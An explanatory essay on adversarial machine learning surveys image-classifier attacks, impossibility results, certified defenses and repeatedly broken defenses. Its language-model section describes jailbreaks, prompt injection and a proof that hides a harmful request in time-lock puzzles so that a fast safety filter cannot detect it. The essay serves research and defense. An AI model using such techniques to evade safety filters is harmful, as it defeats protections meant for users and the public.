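# Which AI vulnerabilities to study when no complete defense is in sight

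## Adversarial attacks, defenses, and why a complete defense looks out of reach

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model fail. The failure may be a mislabeled image or email, a lost board game, or an answer that the developer trained the model to withhold. Researchers have studied such inputs since 2004 and have proposed many defenses, but other researchers have broken most of them.

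*A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, by Athalye, gives a standard example. It starts with a picture that Inception v3, a Google image classifier with 1,000 possible labels, correctly labels as a cat, and alters it so that the network labels it "guacamole". The network computes its answer from the pixel values by smooth arithmetic, so anyone who has its weights (the numbers set in training) can compute a gradient, which shows how much slightly increasing each pixel value would change the probability of "guacamole". The attack moves all the values a small step in the direction that raises this probability, limits each value's total change to 2/255 of the brightness range, and repeats. After 100 rounds, the network assigns "guacamole" a probability of about 99%, but a person cannot tell the two pictures apart.

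### What an attacker wants, knows and can do

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In the cat example, the attacker wants one particular wrong label, has white-box access (sees the weights and can compute gradients) and may change each pixel value by at most 2/255. A change whose size must stay within a fixed limit is called a norm-bounded perturbation. Size here means the largest change to any single pixel value. Another common measure is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, treating each image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. An unrestricted adversary has no such limit and may submit any input.

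*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one a claim of security tends to be either impossible to disprove or trivially false. White-box access became the usual condition for testing defenses of image classifiers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that this access permits the strongest attacks, and that a defense that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is known.

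A defense can also look strong because its testers used the wrong attack. In *Wild Patterns*, a lecture on twenty years of the field, Biggio (2025) recalls a detector of malicious PDF files that Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov published in 2013. Their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded on half of the malicious files against a linear classifier, but on only 0.025% against a nonlinear one. They had no rigorous explanation and guessed that the nonlinear transformation hid the relevant features from an attacker. Also in 2013, Biggio's group published an attack that follows gradients through nonlinear classifiers, and in 2014 Šrndić and Laskov used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

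An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it faces, and only tests against adaptive attacks give much evidence that a defense will last. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) says that a study that tries one fixed perturbation against one fixed defense cannot support any claim about an attacker who knows the defense or can keep trying.

These tests aim to measure worst-case robustness, meaning how well a model does on the most damaging input an attacker can find. Performance on typical inputs, even very noisy ones, is a poor guide to it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples", compared random noise with adversarial changes on handwritten digits. Random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified. Adversarial changes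 about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

The same paper contains an early version of adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks found against it. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial digits, refreshed it continually and mixed it into the training data. They wanted to improve ordinary accuracy, and test error fell below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for the best alternative they cite for a network of that size. Researchers began using the method as a defense later. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) noted that no model had yet resisted adversarial changes while keeping the best accuracy on clean inputs.

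Szegedy and colleagues also found that attacks often transfer, meaning that an attack built against one model also works on another, though the rate varied widely. Images built against one linear digit classifier fooled a second, similar one 87% of the time, while images built against the second fooled a small neural network only 2% of the time. Some attacks transferred even between models trained on separate halves of the data. An attacker without white-box access can therefore build the attack on a substitute model. Transfer also suggests that at least part of the weakness comes from something the models share, such as the data or the training method, rather than from chance in a single training run.

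A universal attack is a single attack that works across many inputs or requests. An example is a string of text that makes a language model comply with whatever harmful request precedes it. A universal attack can also transfer, meaning that it works on multiple models.

### From spam filters to language models

Early work on adversarial attacks dealt with spam. Biggio gives the example of a filter that adds up the weights of the words in a message and marks it as spam if the total is above zero. An advertisement containing "start" (+2), "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year" (+1 each) scores 6. The spammer misspells two words as "St4rt" and "b4ng", which removes 3 points, and adds "campus" (−4), a word that tends to occur in legitimate mail. The total falls to −1 and the message gets through. Researchers analyzed such evasion from 2004 on. In 2013, Biggio's group and Szegedy's group independently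 turned the search for these changes into an optimization problem they could solve using gradients, and deep image classifiers became the main object of study.

From 2022, large language models became targets too. The typical attacks on them are jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. In prompt injection, text that the model should merely process, such as a web page or an email, contains instructions that the model follows. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) reports that no defense against prompt injection has proven robust and that many were broken within weeks of publication.

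### Exploits, mechanisms and milestones

If defenders cannot stop every attack, researchers have to choose which failures are worth studying. Much of the disagreement about that choice depends on the difference between an exploit and a failure mechanism. An exploit is one input or trick that makes a system fail, while a failure mechanism is a cause inside a model or its training that produces many exploits.

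The guacamole cat shows how a defense can stop one attack but fail against a modified version. When Athalye rotated the doctored picture by 22.5 degrees, the classifier no longer labeled it guacamole. *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), by labsix, the student group behind the example, reports that a slight rotation restored the label "tabby cat". Rotating incoming images could therefore defeat the original attack, but Athalye then modified it to average the gradient at each step over ten random rotations of up to 45 degrees either way. He also raised the limit on the change to each pixel value to 8/255. The new picture was classified as guacamole at angles across that whole range.

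*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes the full method, which also handles zoom, blur and changes of viewpoint. The group used it to print a plastic turtle that the classifier labeled a rifle from every viewpoint. Rotation had disabled one exploit without changing the mechanism that made it work, and no one needed to understand that mechanism to get around the fix.

Exploits are easy to recognize and count. Identifying the mechanism behind them is harder, because a researcher has to show that one cause lies behind many failures, not just describe a plausible one. But removing a mechanism also removes exploits that nobody has found yet, and being able to describe it lets people predict where a system will fail next.

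An intermediate milestone is a goal short of complete defense, chosen because researchers should learn something about the full problem by reaching it or failing to. One example is keeping an image classifier's label correct under any change of at most 8/255 per pixel value. Researchers don't expect real attackers to stay within this limit, but they hope the restricted problem has the same core difficulty as the full one and is easier to measure. That hope holds in some cases and not in others, so a milestone can be precise and hard to reach but still uninformative.

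All this assumes that a complete defense is out of reach for now. One reason to think so is that past defenses have repeatedly failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), for instance, got around seven of nine defenses accepted at a single conference. The other reason is a set of mathematical results that also cover defenses nobody has tried, though each result depends on assumptions that real systems may not meet.

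### The argument from high-dimensional geometry

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a task simple enough to analyze exactly. A model has to tell which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a random point lies on in 500-dimensional space. They trained a neural network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. But a gradient search along the surface of the inner sphere found points that the network got wrong at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Almost every point on the sphere was therefore close to an error, even though errors were too rare to find by random testing.

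Their theorem explains how both can be true. Suppose a model mislabels a small fraction of the inner sphere, and suppose it could arrange those errors so as to keep them as far as possible from a typical point. The best arrangement, by an older result in geometry, is a cap: all the points above a certain height, like the region around the North Pole. On an ordinary globe a cap with 1% of the surface reaches only 11.5 degrees from the pole, so a traveler on the equator has 78.5 degrees still to go. In high dimensions almost all of the surface lies very near the equator, whichever direction one picks as north. The height of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions follows, very nearly, a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n. A cap that holds a fraction μ of the surface therefore has to begin at a height of about

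Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A typical point has a height close to zero, so this is also roughly its distance from the nearest error.

A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. In that many dimensions, with an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and √3072 is 55.4, so the distance is 0.042, or about 4% of the radius. If the error rate falls by a factor of ten thousand, to one in a million, Φ⁻¹ rises only to 4.75 and the distance to 8.6%, about twice as far. The cap is the best case for the defender, because any other arrangement of the same errors brings them closer. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three different designs and found their errors about as far away as the bound allows, so a better architecture could help on this task only by reducing the error rate.

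The theorem assumes that the data are spread evenly over a sphere and that the model makes some errors. It does not apply to a model with no errors, such as a simpler network that Gilmer and colleagues trained with unlimited data, which found a perfect boundary between the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs another robust classifier for the same data using a different method.

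Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, moved the argument closer to real images. Their images fill a cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1, and they replaced the assumption about errors with one about the data: no class of images may crowd too tightly into a small region. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, so that U = 1 means a perfectly even spread. For any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, a random image is either misclassified already or within straight-line distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

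1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

With U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97%. A distance of 1 is small, since opposite corners of a 3,072-dimensional cube are 55.4 apart. So if photographs of cats looked like random static, no classifier could protect them from changes this small.

They do not, and the bound is extremely sensitive to that. If a class used only half of the available range for each pixel, U would be 2 to the power 3,072, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε passed 18, a third of the way across the cube. Neighboring pixels in a real photograph are strongly correlated, which concentrates the images much further. Shafahi and colleagues make this point themselves. They showed that enlarging handwritten digits by copying each pixel multiplies the number of dimensions but leaves the fundamental limit unchanged, after allowing for the larger scale. They also compared enlarged digits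 with CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs with nearly the same number of dimensions, and found classifiers far easier to fool on the photographs. The complexity of the images seems to matter more than their number of dimensions, and nobody knows the true density of natural images well enough to put it into the formula.

Measurements on handwritten digits support the same conclusion. Gilmer and colleagues described a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST, a standard collection of such digits, and lies 6.59 away from a digit on average. They also trained an ordinary network, which made errors on 0.7% of digits, and its nearest errors were only 1.3 away. Geometry alone would have allowed a margin about five times as wide. Most of the network's weakness must therefore come from something else, presumably what it learned and how, which research into mechanisms might be able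 to change. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) seems right to call the sphere result "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible".

Human vision gives a further reason for doubt. The cube theorem holds for any rule that assigns labels to images, including a person's judgment. People do not mistake a cat for guacamole when the image's pixel values shift by 2/255, so natural images must be concentrated enough for a classifier with that much robustness to exist. It is less certain how much larger a shift people can withstand. No one can compute gradients through a human brain, so nobody has run a white-box attack on a person. Also, perturbations optimized against many models at once sometimes begin to look to people like the attacker's target label.

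### Impossibility results for language models

Text offers no obvious counterpart to an invisible change, since a reader can see every edit to a prompt. Theorists have therefore looked for other quantities to bound. One of the earliest results is also the easiest to follow. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, a well-behaved one and a badly behaved one. Safety training has pushed the share of the bad source, α, down to almost nothing. A prompt then works as evidence about which source the text comes from. Each sentence typical of the bad source multiplies the odds in its favor by a factor of about e^β, where β measures how easy the two sources are to tell apart. Since the odds grow exponentially, even a minute α does not hold out for long. A prompt of

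(1/β) · (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

sentences is enough to bring the model's average behavior to within ε of a level that the bad source never rises above, on a scale from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good.

Wolf and colleagues estimated ln 1/α at between 18 and 30 and β at between 5 and 20 for Meta's LLaMA models. With ln 1/α = 20, which makes the bad source's share about two in a billion, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4.7 sentences. If training cut the share by another factor of a thousand, the attacker would need less than one and a half more sentences. In one model, β was about five times as high after safety training with human feedback as before it. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that the training may make bad behavior rarer but also easier to trigger.

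The result assumes a bad source that stays bad whatever the prompt, differs clearly from the good one, and has a share above zero. It would not apply if training removed a behavior altogether, and Wolf and colleagues point out that it might not apply if prompts were capped in length. They could not extract the bad source from a real model, so they used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly instead. The behaviors they measured, such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration, are matters of tone and opinion. But a prompt can elicit accurate help with a dangerous task only if the model has the necessary knowledge.

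Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reached a similar conclusion by applying the geometric argument to the space of a model's possible output distributions. They too assume that a model can still produce harmful outputs after safety training. But their analysis also led them to change the training objective in a way that made models safer on two standard sets of harmful requests without using more training compute.

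A developer may accept that the model itself can be manipulated and put a filter in front of it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no filter that runs much faster than the model can stop every attack, whatever its design or training data. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which encrypt a message so that anyone can recover it, but only after a set amount of computation that no one can shorten. The attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random choices of wording in an innocent-looking prompt. A model with enough compute to solve the puzzle recovers the request and carries it out. The faster filter can't solve it, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

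The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers would grant, and that the filter uses much less compute than the model, which is the reason for using a filter. Its weak point is the model, because Ball and colleagues prove only that *some* language model defeats every fast filter. They construct one that unpacks hidden puzzles and obeys the instructions inside. They concede that its behavior may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have turned out to be real, citing a flaw in Ethereum contracts that cost more than 60 million dollars in 2016. Still, the proof does not show that any deployed model behaves this way. It also does not rule out a filter as capable as the model, which would take much more compute, or a monitor that reads the model's internal activity, because the theorem covers only filters without access to the weights. Their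 companion result on output filters applies when the harm in an answer is itself hard to recognize, which excludes answers such as a recipe for a known poison.

A third argument concerns defenses that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no rewriting rule can at once be continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every output safe. If the prompts form one connected space with a safe region and an unsafe region, some prompt on the border is the limit of a series of safe prompts but is not strictly safe itself. A continuous rule that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must also leave this border prompt unchanged. A computer has checked the theorem and its extensions in the proof language Lean.

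The mathematics is therefore sound, but it covers very little. A prompt exactly on the border is a mild failure. The stronger version, in which a whole region stays unsafe, holds only if danger rises steeply enough near the border. More importantly, the theorem does not cover safety training, output filters, human review, or defenses that refuse some prompts. Bhatt and colleagues list all of these exclusions, which include most of the safeguards a company would deploy.

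### Certified defenses

Some restricted problems do have certified defenses, which come with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit succeeds. The spam filter above is simple enough to certify by hand. Suppose that it looks only at the seven words whose weights Biggio gives, including "university" at −3, and that the spammer may change one word. The most damaging change is to add "campus", which lowers the score from 6 to 2, still spam, so no one-word attack on this message exists. If the spammer may change two words, adding both "campus" and "university" lowers the score to −1, so the filter can't be certified against two-word changes to this message.

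The example shows how a certificate differs from a test. A certificate can only underestimate robustness, whereas testing can only overestimate it because, as Biggio explains, a better attack might succeed where one has failed. To certify a neural network, the defender has to bound the effect of infinitely many possible changes passing through many layers, and loose bounds at each layer soon add up to a total bound too loose to be useful. Early methods worked for small networks and small changes, and Shafahi and colleagues noted in 2018 that they gave guarantees only for training images and that these guarantees often failed to carry over to new images. Randomized smoothing, from 2019, scales better. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The size of the majority determines a distance within which no change to the image could overturn the vote.

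A certificate covers only changes within its stated limit. A proof about changes of at most 2/255 per pixel value does not cover a sticker, a rotation or a different photograph, all of which an unrestricted adversary can use. Certifying a language model would first require defining mathematically which inputs the guarantee covers and which outputs count as harmful. Biggio considers certification feasible "only in simple/tractable cases" and says that security for language models remains ill-defined.

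Biggio is more hopeful about tasks with few input dimensions and attackers whose options are limited. One such task is screening for malicious database commands in a web firewall, where retraining against attacks raised measured robustness from 40% to more than 90%. This test result is not a certificate, but the task has the features that make certificates possible, because the attacker has to keep the command working, which rules out most changes.

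## Small pixel changes: a precise problem and its broken defenses

Most research on defending image classifiers has dealt with one restricted problem. The attacker receives a random test image, may change it by at most a small fixed amount, and wins if the classifier mislabels it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found these rules in well over fifty recent papers. The standard version uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats, trucks and airplanes. Each pixel value may change by at most 8/255.

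The rules caught on because they make the problem exact. To score a classifier on altered images, a tester has to know the right answer for each one. If the limit is small enough, the right answer never changes. A cat is still a cat after any change of at most 8/255, so no person has to check. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced this way of scoring in 2014. Gilmer and colleagues, who include that paper's lead author, Ian Goodfellow, report that it was meant as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that a solution would carry over to other problems.

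Attacks under these rules also run automatically. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher who has helped break dozens of defenses, contrasted this with ordinary software in a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. People have to hunt for the bugs in a compiled program one at a time, but anyone who can train a neural network can also attack it, because both tasks use gradients. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors, and an attack adjusts the input to increase them. Researchers can then rank any two defenses by a single number, robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

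### The objective and the attacks

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an image, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. The loss L is a number that grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, in this case every δ that moves each pixel value by at most 8/255, and E is the average over images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer part is the defender's problem of choosing weights that keep even this worst loss small. If the whole expression came close to zero, almost no allowed attack would work, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Earlier defenses had mostly aimed to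 stop particular known attacks.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so attackers approximate it. The simplest approximation comes from a classifier that only adds up weighted pixel values. Suppose it has one weight for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight is either 0.01 or -0.01. The attacker raises a pixel value by 8/255 where the weight is positive and lowers it by 8/255 where the weight is negative. Each change shifts the score by only 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, but all 3,072 shifts go in the same direction and add up to about 0.96. If the score is in log-odds, that is enough to lower a label's probability from 62% to 38%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.017, less than a fiftieth as much.

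For a neural network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, makes a single step of size ε:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values and "sign" keeps only its direction for each one. On a simple classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, where the method finds the exact worst case, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although with a generous limit of a quarter of the brightness range. For deep networks it is only an approximation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks respond along the direction of this attack and found more bends there than along random directions, which contradicts the idea that the attack works because networks are nearly linear around each image.

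The stronger attack, now standard, is projected gradient descent. It takes many small gradient steps within the limit, as in the guacamole example, but it lowers the probability of the right label instead of raising the probability of a chosen wrong label.

An attack that raises the network's loss step by step can get stuck at a low local maximum. To test how much the starting point mattered, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack on individual images from 100,000 random starting points within the limit. The runs ended at many different altered images but reached nearly the same loss, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and that a network trained to withstand this attack would therefore withstand the others of that kind.

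Their version of adversarial training follows directly. At each step, the program attacks the current network on a batch of images, then updates the weights to classify the altered images correctly. They described robustness to a well-defined class of attackers as "an important stepping stone towards fully resistant deep learning models", so it is an intermediate milestone in the sense used here. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of images correctly under attack.

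### Defenses that hid the gradient

Other researchers looked for defenses that were stronger or needed less computation, and ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted many of them. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini counted 13 and set four aside as out of scope, since some came with mathematical proofs or did not claim to withstand white-box attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* broke seven of the remaining nine, six completely and one partially, while staying within the limits each defense's designers had set.

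All seven defenses failed because, in one way or another, they obfuscated their gradients. A gradient attack needs a gradient that points toward higher loss. A defense obfuscates its gradients if its design removes that signal without removing the adversarial examples. The usual attacks then fail, and the defense looks robust.

Thermometer encoding shows how this happens. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ten digits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break up the near-linear behavior described above. But a small change to a pixel usually leaves the digits the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attackers ran the network with the real encoding but computed gradients with a smooth ramp in its place. The designers' own attack had left accuracy at 50% under changes of about 8/255, and the new one reduced it to zero. Combined with adversarial training,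 the encoding had seemed to reach 80%, but the new attack reduced that to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone.

Randomness can also hide the gradient. One defense resized each incoming image by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a larger frame, so a gradient computed for one random choice was of little use for the next. The best attack its designers tried reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they dismissed attacking all the random choices together as "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradient over a sample of those choices, the same method that had kept the cat classified as guacamole when rotated, reduced accuracy to zero.

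In other cases the gradient has to pass through so many calculations that it shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. This happened with PixelDefend, which replaces each image with a nearby one that is more probable under a generative model. Its accuracy fell from 46% to 9% once attackers computed gradients using a simple approximation of the replacement step.

Both surviving defenses were forms of adversarial training. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues. The other came with a much weaker claim, about 16% accuracy at roughly half the usual limit, because its designers had already tested it with a strong attack.

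*Obfuscated Gradients* also listed symptoms that should make a tester suspicious: an attack with many steps does no better than one with a single step, white-box access doesn't help the attacker, a larger limit doesn't make attacks more successful, or attacks sometimes fail even with no limit at all. Thermometer encoding had shown the second symptom before anyone broke it. Images built against a different network had reduced its accuracy to 67%, but the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, had left it at 80%.

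Defenses kept failing after the list appeared. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more from ICLR and two other top conferences. Most of the designers had learned to attack their own work, and only three of the thirteen papers lacked an adaptive attack, according to Carlini's *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020). But the attacks were too weak, and most of the defenses again made the gradient hard to follow, though their papers often argued at length that they did not. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

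Carlini blames the broken defenses partly on the difficulty of the task and partly on the incentives. Each big conference was receiving fifty to a hundred such defenses, more than the few qualified reviewers could handle, so some flawed ones got through by luck. And a designer who spends months on a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish.

### Sabre and "Ensemble everything everywhere"

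Two cases from 2024 suggest that the skill of testing defenses had spread slowly, and that testers make mistakes as well.

Sabre filters an image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. IEEE S&P, a top computer security conference, accepted the paper in 2024. It reported that when attackers could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defense. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) pointed out results in the paper that no correct test could produce. Accuracy stayed at about 93% even when the attacker could change every pixel value by half the brightness range, which is enough to turn any picture into a uniform gray rectangle. On a set of spoken commands, Sabre was more accurate under attack than without one.

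The original test code had replaced the filter's true gradient with a crude estimate. When Carlini removed the replacement, Sabre's accuracy fell to zero. The designers then released three revised versions, and a similarly small code change defeated each one. The first revision added a rounding step whose computed gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples, and Carlini corrected it by inserting one function call. The next rounded pixel values to eight levels, which made the gradient zero, so he skipped the rounding while searching for an attack and restored it for the test.

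The final version had no rounding. In a demonstration Carlini showed in his talk, it labeled 92% of clean images correctly, and the designers' own attack raised this to 100% on the images tested. He reasoned that if following the gradient in one direction raised accuracy, following it in the other might lower it, so he put a minus sign in front of the step size. Accuracy fell to 5% (his paper gives 4%), below the 10% expected from guessing randomly among ten labels.

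The designers replied that they had considered attacks tailored to Sabre outside the scope of their paper. They also said that their filter removes more noise when it finds more, which would explain the gains under attack but cannot explain high accuracy on gray rectangles. They granted that such images exist in theory but said that a given attack might not find them. That is true of a weak attack, but it isn't evidence that the defense works.

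*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, was a more serious proposal. It draws on biology and needs no adversarial training. The defense makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, feeds them to one network, and trains a separate classifier on each of several internal layers. It then rescales the classifiers' scores and takes the third highest for each label, so that a few fooled layers cannot decide the outcome. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the best known. A more intuitive sign of success was that when an attacker started from a blank image and pushed it toward "cat" without any limit, the result had features of a cat, as it does with networks known to be robust.

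Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with the published code and initially measured a robust accuracy of 62%. A standard attack with 500 steps reduced this to 54%. They then built the attack against a copy that averaged the layers' scores and transferred the results to the real defense, which lowered accuracy to 33%. Averaging over the random noise lowered it to 28%, and more steps with a different loss lowered it to 11%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 kinds of object, accuracy fell from 48% to 14%. Their tests used 100 images and did not cover the larger, adversarially trained versions that produced Fort and Lakshminarayanan's highest figures, because those models were not public.

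The first version of this evaluation was wrong. The attack ran in stages, and the code measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the changes added up. Fort found the error, and *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that some pixel values had changed by as much as 160/255, twenty times the limit. He argued that the defense keeps "non-trivial robustness" against attacks that stay within the limit. The corrected results support this in a narrow sense, since 11% is better than the zero an undefended network would score, but it is far below what adversarial training achieves. The cat-like images turned out to be poor evidence of robustness, because although robust networks tend to produce them, networks that are not robust can too.

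### The leaderboard since 2020

Carlini's talk also looks at the field's best papers. RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses, tests each entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. If someone has found a stronger attack on an entry, RobustBench ranks that entry by the resulting lower accuracy. An ordinary network in its CIFAR-10 table labels 94.78% of clean images correctly and 0.0% under attack at 8/255. Several published defenses at the bottom of the table score below 2% under attack.

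The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%. The best score rose from 59.53% at the start of 2020 to 65.87% by that October. Progress then slowed, as the best result of 2021 was 66.56%, nothing from 2022 beat it, and two entries from 2023 reached 70.69% and 71.07%. A network that Bartoldson and colleagues presented in 2024 scored 73.71%. It was still first in April 2026, when the table contained no entry from 2025 or 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed it first that June.

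Carlini said in 2024 that the trend up to 2020 would have led to something like 90% by then, but that the field had plateaued instead. "Plateaued" was a little harsh, since the share of images that attackers could flip fell from 34% in October 2020 to 26% in 2024. The record has not moved since, but the table doesn't show whether researchers tried to beat it and failed or turned to other problems, such as language models.

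Much of the later improvement came from scale. The leading network trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training images. No other kind of defense has overtaken adversarial training, and the other entries near the top also build on it.

### What adversarial training bought and what it cost

The gains from adversarial training have lasted. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy under attack in 2017, and years of stronger attacks have lowered that figure by about two points, while the accuracy claimed for most rival defenses fell to zero or near it. Against an attacker who stays within the limit on pixel changes, the best networks have gone from no protection to resisting about three attacks in four, even when the attacker knows every weight.

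Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with normally trained models. The 98 CIFAR-10 models in the standard category labeled 87.5% of clean images correctly on average, 12 points below the best normally trained model. They were 7.6 points below normally trained models with the same or a similar architecture, and made more than twice as many mistakes as those models. The loss is larger on harder tasks such as CIFAR-100, where the gap to a matched architecture averages 17.5 points, or 14 where Bunzel could match the architecture exactly. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models reach 93.7% on clean images, still almost 6 points below the best normally trained model.

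Training also takes more computing power, since the program has to attack the network at every step. With a seven-step attack, each update needs about eight gradient computations instead of one. Mądry and colleagues found that a network also has to be much larger to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, presumably because the boundary between the classes has to bend around a box of altered images instead of passing between single points.

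The protection is also narrow, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists among the method's lasting weaknesses that robustness to one kind of attack does not carry over to others. Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this with the most successful defense of its time, the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues, which other researchers had repeatedly tried and failed to break within its limit. They used two attacks that left every digit readable to a person. In one, the attacker could change the background freely but not the digit, and accuracy fell to zero. In the other, they drew a single straight line across the image at a random angle. This needed no gradients or knowledge of the network, and half of the time it produced an error within six tries.

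### Whether the rules match any real attacker

Gilmer and colleagues offered those tests as part of a broader objection. Many papers on small changes presented them as a security threat, so the group asked who would actually attack that way and sorted attackers by how much control each has over the input.

| Constraint on the attacker | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that no person could notice | None found |
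| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would look or sound normal to a person | Hidden command to a voice assistant in a television advertisement |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or function | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

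The boxing match shows how far the standard rules are from practice. A pirate wants to stream a pay-per-view fight to people who have not paid, and has to get past a program that compares the stream with the original. The viewers must still be able to enjoy the fight, but they are on the pirate's side and will put up with a cropped picture, a wide border or a recording filmed off a television screen. Pirates already make these large, obvious changes, and they gain nothing by keeping each pixel within 8/255 of the original.

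An attacker also has little reason to subtly alter a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it, another example that papers often use. Putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down takes no expertise and works every time. The car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them over. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need their changes to be unnoticeable, and found none. Even for such an attacker, the largest change to any pixel value would be a poor measure of how noticeable the changes are. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is almost impossible to see, but for most images it counts as a large change by this measure.

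Gilmer and colleagues also proposed the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. Most defenses against small changes make this attack easier because they cause more errors on such images. On Bunzel's figures, the average robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies one clean image in eight, while the best ordinary model misclassifies one in 200. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that a loss of ordinary accuracy should count as a loss of security unless the designer can show otherwise.

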